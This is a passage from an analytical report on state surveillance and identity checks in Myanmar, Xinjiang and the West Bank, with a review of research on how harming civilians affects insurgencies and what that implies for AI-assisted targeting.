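Internal security forces rely heavily on identity checks because, unlike an army that has to locate someone before bombing them, police at a checkpoint only need to know who is in front of them. Security forces compare a person's card number, face or phone with a list of wanted people. AI can recognise the face and help decide who goes on the list. In Myanmar, most of the evidence is of officers looking up card numbers in a large database. In Xinjiang, in western China, software also picked out people for police to investigate. The Israeli army uses facial recognition at some checkpoints in the West Bank.

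### Myanmar's "fugitive arrest machine"

Myanmar's system is the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS). Police have nicknamed it the "fugitive arrest machine", an officer told Frontier Myanmar. It depends on a national database that the regime has been building since 2022, when clerks copied the paper records of about 52 million people into computers. By mid-2023 they had added 13 million household records, according to *Myanmar Military Junta's Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years* (Htaike Htaike Aung, 2025), an analysis for the Myanmar Internet Project. Police can use household records to see whom a wanted person lives with.

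The regime has tied other records to the same identity numbers. In March 2022 it ordered all phone users to re-register their SIM cards with an ID number, an address and a photograph of their face, according to the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar. Separate systems log hotel guests, airline passengers and people liable for conscription. Htaike Htaike Aung regards all of these, including PSMS, as tools built on one central database, but how well they work together is less clear. In Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026), the researcher Su Mon Thazin Aung cites a security industry insider who said PSMS was not yet fully integrated. She adds that the authorities still rely heavily on informers and on watchlists that officials compile by hand.

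Human Rights Myanmar dates the start of PSMS to March 2024, while DVB (November 2026), a Burmese broadcaster registered in Thailand, dates it to March 2025. They may be referring to different stages. Officials were already screening people against the database at airports and passport offices in 2023, and they extended the checks to highway checkpoints in early 2025 and later to people's homes. A resident of Yangon told DVB that soldiers, police and local officials went into houses, photographed everyone inside and compared their papers with data on a tablet. People close to the administration said the officials were looking for striking civil servants, people linked to the resistance, fugitives and potential conscripts.

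Campaigners often cite 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Human Rights Myanmar describes this as the military's own count of "fugitives" flagged by the system, and names no region. Frontier Myanmar, citing Eleven Media, says police in Mandalay Region alone made the arrests. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* also attributes about 1,650 arrests to the Mandalay police, but dates them to March and April. If the figure covers only Mandalay, the national total must have been higher, but DVB (August 2026) cites a pro-military outlet that put the total for the whole country at more than 1,600.

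Those arrested included alleged deserters and people whom police called common criminals, so not all of the arrests were political. The regime also has a reason to exaggerate the system's success, since people who believe it catches everyone will be deterred whether or not it does. Nobody has published how many travellers police checked to make the arrests, or how many of the people arrested were later released.

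The number of people on the list is also uncertain. According to Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026), the Spring Revolution Database reported in early 2026 that PSMS held personal data on about 50,000 targeted people. The group collects evidence of the military's crimes for future prosecutions. Su Mon Thazin Aung also gives a figure of about 50,000, possibly from the same source. Neither account explains how the figure was calculated. If it is roughly right, the regime is looking for about one in every thousand people in Myanmar.

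ACLED reported in July 2026 that direct attacks on civilians, which include arrests, abductions and arson, had in May reached their highest level since February 2024. Targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, were most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay. ACLED connects them to PSMS and other digital surveillance but does not count the arrests that PSMS produced. Arrests would be easier in the cities the military holds even with paper lists. By its own count, the military also detained more than 20,000 people over online content between 2024 and May 2026. Many of those cases probably began with somebody reading a post, since pro-military networks watch social media for critics.

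### Does PSMS use AI?

Human Rights Myanmar says that PSMS combines AI and facial recognition with digital ID cards and can identify a person from a picture of their face alone. Witnesses describe much simpler checks. Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were checking details by hand. At a border bridge in Tachileik, an immigration officer entered a man's card number and the screen showed the words "Black List". In Mon State, soldiers took a traveller's ID number and checked it on their phones. In November 2026, DVB still described officials typing in personal details. None of these accounts, which come from several parts of the country over about a year and a half, describes a camera recognising anyone.

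Some of the campaigners also word their claims cautiously. Htaike Htaike Aung writes that PSMS "is assessed to be" a combination of facial recognition and networked cameras, and that the camera network is "presumed" to feed into it. In a submission to a UN review, Human Rights Myanmar lists the AI functions of PSMS under the heading "potential". Elsewhere, the group describes PSMS as a national database of people considered a threat, which police and soldiers check IDs against.

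Facial recognition also needs stored faces. Su Mon Thazin Aung writes that the regime has digitised 52 million biometric records, but this seems to confuse two projects. The 52 million are mostly old paper records that clerks typed up. In the separate biometric project, officials scan fingerprints, irises and faces, and the regime said in August 2023 that it had covered seven million people. The smaller number does not rule out facial recognition, because a watchlist of 50,000 people needs only 50,000 photographs, which the regime can take from SIM registrations or arrest files. The officials photographing families in Yangon may be collecting more photographs.

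The evidence that AI is used is much stronger in the cities. Human Rights Myanmar says that Chinese companies, including Huawei, supplied street cameras with software that compares faces with police mugshots. According to Su Mon Thazin Aung, police have arrested protesters after matching their faces in camera footage with a database. She also quotes a security specialist who thought automated matching of names, numbers and faces had supported the 1,657 arrests. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026) mention reports of iris scans at checkpoints but say the full impact of PSMS is hard to measure.

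A traveller sees only the policeman's tablet, so witnesses could easily miss face matching that happens elsewhere. But that does not show that PSMS is an AI system, and the only evidence so far that it is one comes from assessments by people outside the regime. It is also unclear who built the system, since some reports credit Russian developers and others Huawei. On the current evidence, Myanmar's police use facial recognition on city cameras, may use it at some checkpoints, and make most checkpoint matches by looking up a number. Nobody has shown that PSMS gives people scores, as Israel's Lavender reportedly does in Gaza.

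### If the database does most of the work

If the lookups account for most of the arrests, a ban on facial recognition or export controls on AI software would leave the system almost intact. The regime would still have typed records, tablets, a mobile connection and a list of names. Foreign governments that want to hinder it would have to target ordinary database software and identity-card contracts, which are harder to restrict because hospitals and passport offices need them too.

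The errors would also be different. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that the paper forms were full of mistakes and unclear entries, and that clerks "often had to guess what was written". A wrong digit might attach one person's record to another's card. Testing a face-matching algorithm would not find that mistake, so an inspector would have to compare entries with the original forms and ask the people concerned.

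In one respect, a plain database makes accountability easier than a model that gives no reasons. Somebody put each name on the list, and a court could order the police to say who did it and on what evidence. Myanmar's police face no technical barrier to answering, but no independent court will order them to.

Facial recognition would still make a big difference. Typing is slow, so the policeman at Mawlamyine had time to check only some of the passengers, while a camera could check everyone. But because few travellers are on the list, most of the matches could be false. If a camera compared each passenger with photographs of 50,000 listed people and confused two different faces once in every million comparisons, it would falsely match about 5% of innocent passengers. Among 1,000 travellers, it would wrongly flag about 49, while only one would be on the list if listed people travelled as often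 as everyone else.

Engineers can require a closer match, which reduces false alarms but misses more of the people on the list. "Facial recognition at checkpoints" can also refer to a different design, in which the camera compares each face only with the photograph on that passenger's own record, to check that the card is genuine. That takes one comparison instead of 50,000, so it would rarely cause trouble for innocent travellers.

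### Living with a watchlist

The individual arrests on record do not appear to involve mistaken identity. In late May 2025 police stopped a university student in southern Shan State. Frontier Myanmar reported that the database had listed her for three years, without her knowledge, as having financed terrorism. Mizzima and Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025) describe arrests that month in what seems to be the same area, and some of these reports may concern her. In June, according to the Spring Revolution Database, the authorities detained a family who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, the mass strike that began after the coup. In August 2026 airport police in Tachileik held a woman whom local police had listed as a fugitive since 2024. Soldiers then drove her away, and DVB's source did not know where they took her.

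In each of these cases the computer seems to have found the person the police wanted. The arrests are arbitrary because the regime treats its political opponents as terrorists, so a teacher who went on strike or a student who gave money may be on the same list as a bomb-maker. A more accurate system would lead to more arrests of political opponents.

Human Rights Myanmar says that officials also add former political prisoners to the system after releasing them under amnesties. People in the system are not always arrested. The man at the Tachileik bridge, a civil servant who had joined the strike, could go home after the officer showed him the screen, but he couldn't leave the country.

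The state doesn't tell people whether they are listed, so some pay to find out. A teacher on strike in Yangon gave a broker K70,000, about US$16, to look up his record, and told Frontier Myanmar he was relieved that it did not mention the strike. Another man needed a replacement identity card, but staff refused to issue one because they could not find an ID number in the database for his grandfather, who died in 1956. Officials had often skipped such checks in the past. He bribed an immigration officer with K250,000 and got his card within a month.

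The evidence that PSMS has increased extortion at checkpoints is weaker. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* cites local sources who say it has, but in its one example, a teacher paid soldiers to release her after they searched her phone, with no match in the database. In a traveller's account in Frontier Myanmar that does not mention PSMS, three bus passengers paid between K50,000 and K100,000 each because police had found protest material on their phones. Police can evidently demand bribes without the system, but a watchlist gives them another threat to make, and passengers who can't check the list can't tell whether the threat is real.

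Some people stay at home. A young man from Mawlamyine told BNI that he tries not to go out unless he has to, even though soldiers had checked his number and found nothing. A security expert with an underground group advised activists to avoid checkpoints where possible, but told Frontier Myanmar that openly refusing to give the regime data "may lead to targeted surveillance". Nobody has measured how many trips people have given up, and fighting and conscription also keep people off the roads.

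There is less evidence about aid, and one account concerns the people giving it. After the March 2025 earthquake, members of resistance groups went into the cities to help. A protest leader from Mandalay told BNI that junior officers would not have known who they were, but that an ID check could now raise suspicion. The regime has said it will eventually require the new identity number for state healthcare and schooling, which could force people who fear the database to choose between registering and going without. When Frontier Myanmar reported in June 2025, its sources had needed the number only for passports and border crossings. Many Rohingya and other stateless people have already lost a way of finding out about aid, because they had no identity card with which to register a SIM and the authorities cut off their phones.

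### Xinjiang: software that proposes suspects

China's government used data in Xinjiang both to find people it already suspected and to decide whom else to suspect. Attackers from the region killed dozens of civilians in 2013 and 2014, but no organised group was fighting the state in a sustained way, so this was not an armed conflict and the rules of policing applied. The government responded to the attacks with what it called the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the phone app through which officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system that gathers data about residents and flags some as potential threats.

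Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and spent 14 months analyzing its code with the German security firm Cure53, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*. They examined what the app asked officials to record and what it treated as suspicious. The code is unusually good evidence of what the designers wanted, and nobody in the Myanmar debate has comparable evidence. However, it cannot show how often or how strictly officials used each function.

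The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom socialised with their neighbours, often avoided using the front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online. Other triggers included using too much electricity, using a phone registered to somebody else, and leaving one's home area without permission. Almost all of this behaviour is lawful and very common. Many of the rules were simple. For example, if the person refuelling a car was not its registered owner, an official was supposed to find out why. Much of this was a checklist that a computer applied to everyone, whatever more advanced software the police had elsewhere.

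Checkpoints, cameras and home visits supplied data to the platform. When it flagged something as irregular, it sent a task to an app on an official's phone. The official questioned the person, often searched their phone, and entered the findings in the app. Police then decided whether to let the person go, keep watching them or detain them. They sent some detainees to political education camps.

According to a leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 among the *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities locked up about two in three of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" and placing 706 in criminal detention. A person nominally reviewed every flag, but it is hard to believe that officials carefully investigated so many people in a week and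 found grounds to confine most of them.

In *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The stated reasons for detention mentioned terrorism or extremism in only about one in ten cases. The platform had flagged one woman because her sister had called her four times from a foreign number. Chinese officials call the camps vocational training centres and credit the campaign with ending the attacks. Even if surveillance helped to stop the attacks, that would not explain why the police needed to detain the woman whose sister had called her.

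### Facial recognition in the West Bank

The clearest example of facial recognition at checkpoints is in the West Bank, which the Israeli army has occupied since 1967. In *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty International describes a system called Red Wolf in the part of Hebron where Israeli settlers live among Palestinians. A camera photographs a Palestinian entering the checkpoint, and software compares the face with a database that contains only Palestinians. If the software finds no match, it adds the face without the person's consent, and soldiers may refuse to let the person through. Soldiers can also stop anyone the database lists as wanted by the army for questioning or arrest.

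In Myanmar, a traveller whom the computer doesn't recognise can usually continue, but in Hebron a person can be turned back just for being unknown. A missing record there can therefore do as much harm as a false match. Residents have a strong incentive to let the army enrol them, because some have to pass the checkpoint to get home.

Israeli soldiers on patrol have a phone app called Blue Wolf. The Washington Post reported in November 2021, based largely on former soldiers' accounts, that the app used colours to show whether to detain a person, arrest them or leave them alone. The army had filled the app's database partly by having units compete to photograph the most Palestinians, including children. The army described such work as routine security operations and part of the fight against terrorism.

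A good argument for automated checks is that they can shorten waits. At Qalandia, a crossing between the West Bank and Jerusalem, workers with permits used to queue for hours. NPR found in 2019 that new gates with facial recognition let them through in minutes. Those gates verify that a permit belongs to the person carrying it, which is the safer design. They help people who already have permits, but do little for a resident of Hebron who must show his face to walk down his own street.

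There are no reliable public figures on false facial recognition matches in the West Bank, but a case from Gaza shows the harm one can cause. In November 2023 Israeli soldiers at a checkpoint detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, who was leaving northern Gaza with his family. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that facial recognition had picked him out, and that Israeli officers said the software sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Abu Toha said soldiers beat him in detention. They released him after about two days, by which time editors and writers abroad were campaigning for him, help that a detainee without such contacts could not count on.

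### Who is listed, and who can object

| | Myanmar | Xinjiang | West Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is listed | Reportedly about 50,000 people, mainly opponents of the regime | Potentially every resident, with Turkic Muslims the main target | Palestinians generally, with some marked as wanted |
| How a person gets off the list | No known procedure | An official may clear a flag; no known appeal | Some can challenge a security ban; no known way to remove a face |
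| What a wrong match or entry costs | Arrest, prosecution for terrorism, or a ban on leaving | Questioning, or confinement in a camp | Refused passage, detention or questioning |
| Who can hear a complaint | Bodies under military control | No independent body | The military administration and Israel's High Court |

Telling the police that they have the wrong person helps a prisoner only if somebody checks. A traveller in Myanmar whose card number matches another man's entry could clear himself with a birth certificate and a phone call to his village, if the police were willing to look into it. It would be much harder for him to prove that he had never given money to the resistance. Challenging an entry was harder still in Xinjiang, because many of the entries were true. The woman in Aksu had nothing to correct, because she really had received four calls from abroad.

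The West Bank is the only one of the three cases with outside review, which covers permits better than facial recognition. Palestinians whom Israel refuses a permit on security grounds can ask the military administration to reconsider and can then petition the High Court, and the security service has withdrawn some bans after such challenges. The state usually shows its evidence to the judges in private, so a petitioner who suspects that the file confuses him with a cousin has to guess what it contains and respond to that.

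## Does harming the wrong people strengthen an insurgency?

Harming civilians strengthened the insurgents in most of the wars where researchers have measured the effect, though usually by a small amount per incident. In Chechnya it seems to have weakened them. Nobody has studied this effect in a war where an army chose its targets with AI, so the evidence comes from older wars, mainly those in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. In Vietnam, however, a computer program graded villages for security, and American planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb.

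### Three routes from a mistake to an attack

Suppose soldiers kill a farmer they mistook for a fighter. His brother may join the insurgents to avenge him. The insurgents may also spread the story in other districts and recruit people who never knew him. His neighbours may not join, but they may stop telling the army who plants bombs on the road, which lets the existing fighters operate more freely.

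Outsiders can seldom observe these mechanisms directly, because insurgents do not publish membership lists and armies classify what informers tell them. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) looked for the pattern of violence that each mechanism should produce. Revenge should raise violence slowly, because a bereaved man needs time to become a fighter, and only near the place where the victim died. Recruitment through propaganda should also be slow but should reach other districts. A loss of information should matter within days, since troops will drive over bombs that nobody reported. Attacks may also drop for a while after civilian deaths, because soldiers may accept more risk to civilians when they are hunting an important commander, so the deaths can coincide with real damage to the insurgents.

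A useful study has to find harm that fell on one place and not another for reasons unrelated to how the war was going there. Simply comparing places where many civilians died with places where few did would be misleading, because armies kill more civilians where there is more fighting, and those places would probably have seen more attacks the following month anyway.

### How rounding decided which hamlets to bomb

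The United States and the South Vietnamese government fought the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency whose part-time fighters lived in their own villages. From July 1969, American advisers and Vietnamese officials regularly answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a single grade for the hamlet, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners considered the grade, along with troop positions and enemy movements, when they allocated bombing missions.

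Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how the program worked. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with all five grades equally likely, then used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate each grade's probability given the answers. It counted an A as five points and an E as one, and rounded the expected score to a whole number. Then it merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade was left.

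The program updated the probabilities using figures for how often each answer would occur in a secure or an insecure hamlet. The military surveyed field officers for these figures, and their estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. Large changes in a hamlet's grade tracked real changes in security, but the exact cutoffs were arbitrary.

That arbitrariness makes the study possible. When the program merged two scores, it averaged their rounded values and rounded the result down. A hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.49 on two groups of questions got a 5 and a 4, which made a B, while one that scored 4.7 and 4.50 got two 5s, which made an A. The two hamlets were practically identical, but planners couldn't see how close they were because the computer never printed the decimals. Dell and Querubin recalculated the decimals from the original answers,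 which survived on tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM.

In the next quarter, American or South Vietnamese bombs or shells hit near hamlets just below a cutoff more often than near hamlets just above it. The share of months with a strike nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 28%. Near the top of the scale, the lowest-scoring A hamlets had about a 5% chance of a strike in a given month, and the highest-scoring B hamlets had about a 10% chance.

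This is a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign a treatment almost as randomly as a coin toss would. The study covers about 12,200 hamlets, and those on either side of a cutoff had looked alike before the program graded them. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a cutoff made no difference to bombing. Dell and Querubin also looked for immediate effects of the grade on other decisions, such as where troops operated, and found none.

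The table gives estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average | Change due to bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
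| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The rise in guerrilla squads matters most for the argument about recruitment, because the squads consisted of local people, not fighters the Viet Cong had moved in from elsewhere. The damage to local government also matters, because the United States was trying to build a state that could survive without American troops.

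The study does not establish why people joined. Bombing could have pushed them into the insurgency by ruining their livelihoods, but its economic effects were weaker and slower than its effects on security, which points more towards grievance. The study also cites interviews that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, conducted with 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968. Volunteers were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government. Common grievances included the killing of a relative and false accusations by officials, which a bad watchlist can produce by the thousands.

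The program also had a feedback loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made planners more likely to bomb it again. The questionnaire could record an increase in Viet Cong activity, but the grade did not show that American bombing had contributed to it.

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 49 percentage points for the effect on guerrilla squads. Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaire that produced the grades, so advisers who misreported could have distorted both, but military records and opinion surveys collected by other people support the same conclusion. More fundamentally, the results apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, and the study cannot show whether those strikes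 helped or hurt. Bombing was also inaccurate. Half the bombs from the common F-105 landed more than 447 feet (about 136 metres) from the target, far enough to hit the wrong part of a village.

A second comparison in the same study suggests that the type of military operation mattered. US Marines commanded one region and placed small units in villages, while the army commanded the neighbouring region and relied on heavy firepower. Near the boundary, the Viet Cong attacked hamlets much less often on the Marines' side. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This evidence is weaker because the boundary comparison covers only 302 hamlets and the two services may have differed in other ways.

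### Slow revenge in Afghanistan, fast reactions in Iraq

Condra and colleagues studied Afghanistan using records from the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) for January 2009 to March 2010. These listed 4,077 civilians killed or wounded by either side and nearly 25,000 violent incidents between ISAF and insurgents. The study matched districts with a similar ethnic make-up and similar recent violence, then compared what happened after ISAF harmed different numbers of civilians in them. It assumes that differences in civilian harm between equally violent districts are largely due to chance, such as whether a shell lands in an empty yard or a full one.

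A typical ISAF incident killed or wounded two civilians and, in an average district of 83,000 people, led to about one more attack over the next six weeks. The effect lasted for months and peaked after about 14 weeks. Attacks did not jump in the first two weeks, as they would if people had stopped giving information, and did not rise in neighbouring districts, as they would if propaganda had spread the anger. Almost all the increase came from areas where most people are Pashtun, an ethnic group whose social code places great importance on revenge. Insurgents caused more than 86% of the civilian casualties in the records, but the study found no similar reaction against them.

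The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The estimated effect of a typical incident is six more attacks in the paper's introduction, but one in its abstract, results and conclusion. A separate calculation in the paper suggests an even smaller effect, about one more roadside bomb attack over two months from ten casualties. Fifteen months is also a short period for studying a slow process.

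ISAF's casualty records began with reports from the units involved, which staff then checked against the news. If soldiers shot a farmer and recorded him as a militant, and no journalist contradicted them, he would not be counted as a civilian. The study therefore measures only the effect of errors that ISAF knew about. It cannot show how a village reacts when the army kills a farmer and insists that he was a fighter, which might well make people angrier.

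The reaction in Iraq was faster. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) tracked Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. Their counts of civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, which compiles them from the media, hospitals and morgues, and their counts of attacks came from the records of the American-led Coalition. The median incident in which Coalition forces killed civilians left two dead. In an average district of about 277,000 people, an incident of that size was followed by roughly 0.9 more attacks than expected in the next week, and the increase lasted between two and five weeks.

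Insurgents also suffered when they killed civilians while attacking troops or officials. They carried out fewer attacks the following week, although this effect was weaker and appeared in only some of the statistical tests. People apparently did not blame the Americans for everything, as many commanders had feared they would.

These reactions were concentrated in the more urban districts. In the less urban half of the country, attacks fell slightly, if anything, after Coalition killings. Districts with a mix of Sunnis, Shiites and Kurds reacted most consistently. (The paper's abstract says that mixed districts did not react against the Coalition, but its tables show that they did.) In Sunni districts, where the insurgency had the most support, there was no clear drop in attacks after insurgents killed civilians. Condra and Shapiro explain the pattern by how able and willing civilians are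 to inform on insurgents. In a city, many people can see what insurgents are doing, and insurgents find it hard to work out who informed on them. In a mixed district, more people may be willing to change sides.

The types of attack support this explanation. After Coalition killings, insurgents carried out more shootings and roadside bombings, which an informer can easily spoil because the attackers have to come close or prepare the site. Mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, became less common. This evidence is indirect, because the study has no data on what anyone told the Coalition.

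The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The figure of 0.9 attacks comes from comparing districts with matching recent histories of violence, while a simpler regression in the same paper implies about 0.015 extra attacks for the same incident, about one-sixtieth as many. Both methods show a rise in violence, but a commander could not use either figure to calculate how many attacks a careful raid would prevent.

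Two years earlier, in 2010, Condra and colleagues had run the same tests on Iraq as on Afghanistan and found no reliable effect in Iraq, partly because of timing. They counted events in two-week periods and mainly looked for slow changes in the trend. In Iraq, people reacted within a week and the effect soon faded, so a study designed to detect slow recruitment could easily miss it.

The two wars also seem to have differed in what limited the insurgents. In the model that Condra and colleagues use, an armed group needs fighters and organisation to carry out attacks, and the army stops some of those attacks. How many it stops depends on how many troops it has and how much people tell them. The Coalition had far more troops relative to the population in Iraq than ISAF had in Afghanistan, so it could act on more tips, and losing a tip hurt its operations more. In Afghanistan, ISAF had fewer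 soldiers to act on information and the insurgents needed fighters more, so a few angry recruits made a bigger difference. This account fits both sets of results, but two wars are too few to test it.

### Tips and payments

Researchers could only infer how harming civilians affects informing until they could count tips. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) uses declassified Coalition reports that chart weekly tips in 13 Iraqi provinces from June 2007 to July 2008. Iraqis could call a national hotline or a local police station, or send an email. Insurgents tried to jam the lines, and according to one American document, three in four of the more than 5,000 daily calls were harassment or death threats. The charts counted only tips that Coalition and Iraqi staff judged useful.

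For each civilian Coalition forces killed, a province produced about 0.8 fewer useful tips the following week, and for each civilian insurgents killed in the fighting, about 0.5 more. The median province received 24 useful tips a week, so an incident in which the Coalition killed two people would reduce that number by about 6%. The loss is modest, but a single tip can be very valuable. Field reports credit tips with leading troops to bomb factories and to one cache of more than 450 anti-tank mines, and an American counterintelligence unit said the tips programme supplied 80% of its human sources.

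People who are angry with the government can safely punish it by withholding information, whereas those who inform on insurgents risk torture and death. This may explain why Coalition killings appear to have had a larger effect on tips than insurgent ones, although the difference is statistically uncertain. Tips rose after insurgents killed civilians, which is evidence against the explanation that tips fell after Coalition killings mainly because people stay indoors after any killing and see less.

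The data cover little more than a year of an unusual war, in which American troops had helicopters and drones and could raid almost any address. The province-level data also don't show whether the people who stopped calling lived near the victims. Shaver and Shapiro used software to read the numbers off printed charts, which adds some error. The results held up when they left out each province in turn, and the journal version (Shaver and Shapiro 2021) reaches the same conclusion about both sides.

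An army can apparently undo some of the damage. Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, examined 4,046 condolence payments that Coalition forces made to civilian victims in Iraq between 2004 and 2008. Insurgent violence fell in places where the Coalition paid, whether in cash or in kind. Silverman argues that payment leads people to see a death as an accident rather than a sign of contempt. If so, civilians' reactions depend on what the army does afterward as well as on the harm itself.

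But the payments were not random, because officers decided whom to pay. A unit that visits bereaved families may also be more careful in other ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the unit's other behaviour. Payment also depends on the army accepting that the victim was a civilian. Barakat, the farm worker who lost his arm near Barisha, is unlikely to be compensated while the US military's official finding is that the men in the van were combatants. Admitting a mistake does not guarantee payment either, as the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi found in al-Qaim.

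### When random shelling reduced attacks

The best-known contrary result comes from Chechnya. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, reported in 2009 that Russian shelling of Chechen villages was followed by substantially fewer insurgent attacks there. He compared the change in attacks in shelled villages with the change in villages that were not shelled. As Dell and Querubin summarise his argument, Russian gunners were often drunk and, by policy, fired at random intervals, so they hit villages largely by chance.

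This evidence is serious because shells that fall more or less at random are as good a natural experiment as the rounding in Vietnam, and arguably an easier one to interpret. The war is also the only one of these in which a state fought insurgents without a foreign army at its side, so in that respect it is the closest to Myanmar. Condra and Shapiro accept that indiscriminate violence may sometimes achieve what the army wants, by frightening people into submission or by killing and driving out enough of them.

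As in Chechnya, attacks seemed to fall after Coalition killings in the less urban parts of Iraq. When the 2010 paper applied its matching method to Iraq, Coalition killings were, if anything, followed by a long decline in attacks. That comparison was poor, though, because the matched districts already differed before the killings.

American strategists in Vietnam also hoped that bombing one village would subdue its neighbours. A leaflet dropped over the countryside showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." Dell and Querubin found little evidence that bombing affected neighbouring places. Where it did, insurgent activity tended to increase there too. They suggest that Vietnamese villagers were so likely to have bombs fall nearby that they learned little from seeing a neighbour hit. Villagers also had no obvious way to throw out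 armed men. The finding fits the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's argument that violence works better when civilians believe it falls only on the guilty. His argument does not explain Chechnya, where shells fell on villages regardless of what anyone in them had done.

The different results may reflect how complete the army's control was, how much violence it was willing to use, or whether fighters could move elsewhere. Fewer attacks in a shelled village would mean less if the same men were now attacking somewhere else. Until someone compares these wars using similar data, the safest conclusion is that harming civilians often helps insurgents, but not always. Shelling villages at random is unlawful even if it reduces attacks, because it breaks the rule of distinction.

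### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measures the effect of AI. The hamlet program comes closest, but it graded places rather than people, relied on questionnaires, and produced a grade that was only one of several things planners considered. The bombs dropped on Vietnamese hamlets could also destroy much more than a missile aimed at one car, so studies of drone strikes in Pakistan are a better guide to missile strikes like that.

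The lesson about cutoffs does carry over. The Vietnam results come from hamlets that planners bombed because a score had fallen slightly below a cutoff, without good intelligence about a particular target there. A person whom an officer adds to a target list by lowering the cutoff is in much the same position. The evidence therefore has little bearing on the most wanted commander in Gaza, who would be a target under any cutoff, but it is much more relevant to the last few thousand names on a list like Lavender's.

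Another parallel with AI targeting is speed. Until 1968, American planners had to answer detailed questions before allocating a bombing mission. As the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that it could allocate more missions. Dell and Querubin think their estimates are most relevant when an air war expands without a matching increase in intelligence. AI makes such an expansion easy, because it can multiply target nominations far faster than an army can train people to check them.

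Many errors might also make an army's violence look indiscriminate, even if the army aimed every strike at a named person. In the invented territory described earlier, about six in seven people on the list are civilians. An army that struck everyone on it would leave about 5,000 families mourning someone who had nothing to do with the insurgency. Their neighbours would know the victims were uninvolved but could not see the scores that had singled them out, so they might reasonably conclude that staying away from the insurgents offers no protection.

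The same system, however, flags 80% of the fighters and only 0.5% of the civilians, so joining the insurgents would make a person 160 times as likely to be listed. Unlike random shelling, this would give anyone who knew the figures a strong reason to stay out of the fighting. But people in a war zone do not know the figures. They know who died, and most of the dead would be civilians. It is unclear whether the difference in risk or the civilian deaths would influence them more, and the answer probably depends on how accurate the list is. If 90% of the people on it were fighters, it would look far more selective to the people living under it.

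The Afghan estimate of one more attack per incident measures the effect of adding one incident to a war that already had many, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of names on a list. If an army made thousands of mistakes, the effects might add up to thousands of extra attacks, level off or, as in Chechnya, reverse.

Losing tips could do more lasting harm to an army that relies on software, because tips are one of the few things that can correct the software's mistakes. In the same invented example, checking the list with informers raised the share of real fighters on it from 14% to 72%. If mistaken strikes silence the informers, the army is left with the original list. An officer may not notice the loss, because phone records keep arriving without anyone's cooperation.

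Surveillance could also reduce the damage. An army that can track phones and watch roads from the air depends less on tips to find a bomb or a known commander, so it may lose less when people stop giving them. That is plausible when the army has already identified its targets correctly, but surveillance does not help it much to discover that it has identified the wrong man. If Condra and colleagues are right that information matters most where an army has the forces to act on it, better technology could even make each lost tip matter more.

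Most of this evidence concerns killing and wounding, while much of the AI in Myanmar, Xinjiang and the West Bank helps to detain people. A wrongful arrest does less harm than a wrongful death, and the police can release the prisoner and compensate him. The RAND interviews suggest that a false accusation can still help turn someone into a volunteer, but they do not show how often. The wars studied here, apart from Chechnya, involved American-led forces whom many people saw as foreign occupiers. In a survey experiment in Afghanistan, which Dell and Querubin cite, people became more favourable to the Taliban after foreign forces harmed them, but did not turn against the Taliban in the same way when the Taliban harmed them. A government fighting its own citizens may get more patience from people who regard its soldiers as their own, and perhaps much less from a minority that does not.

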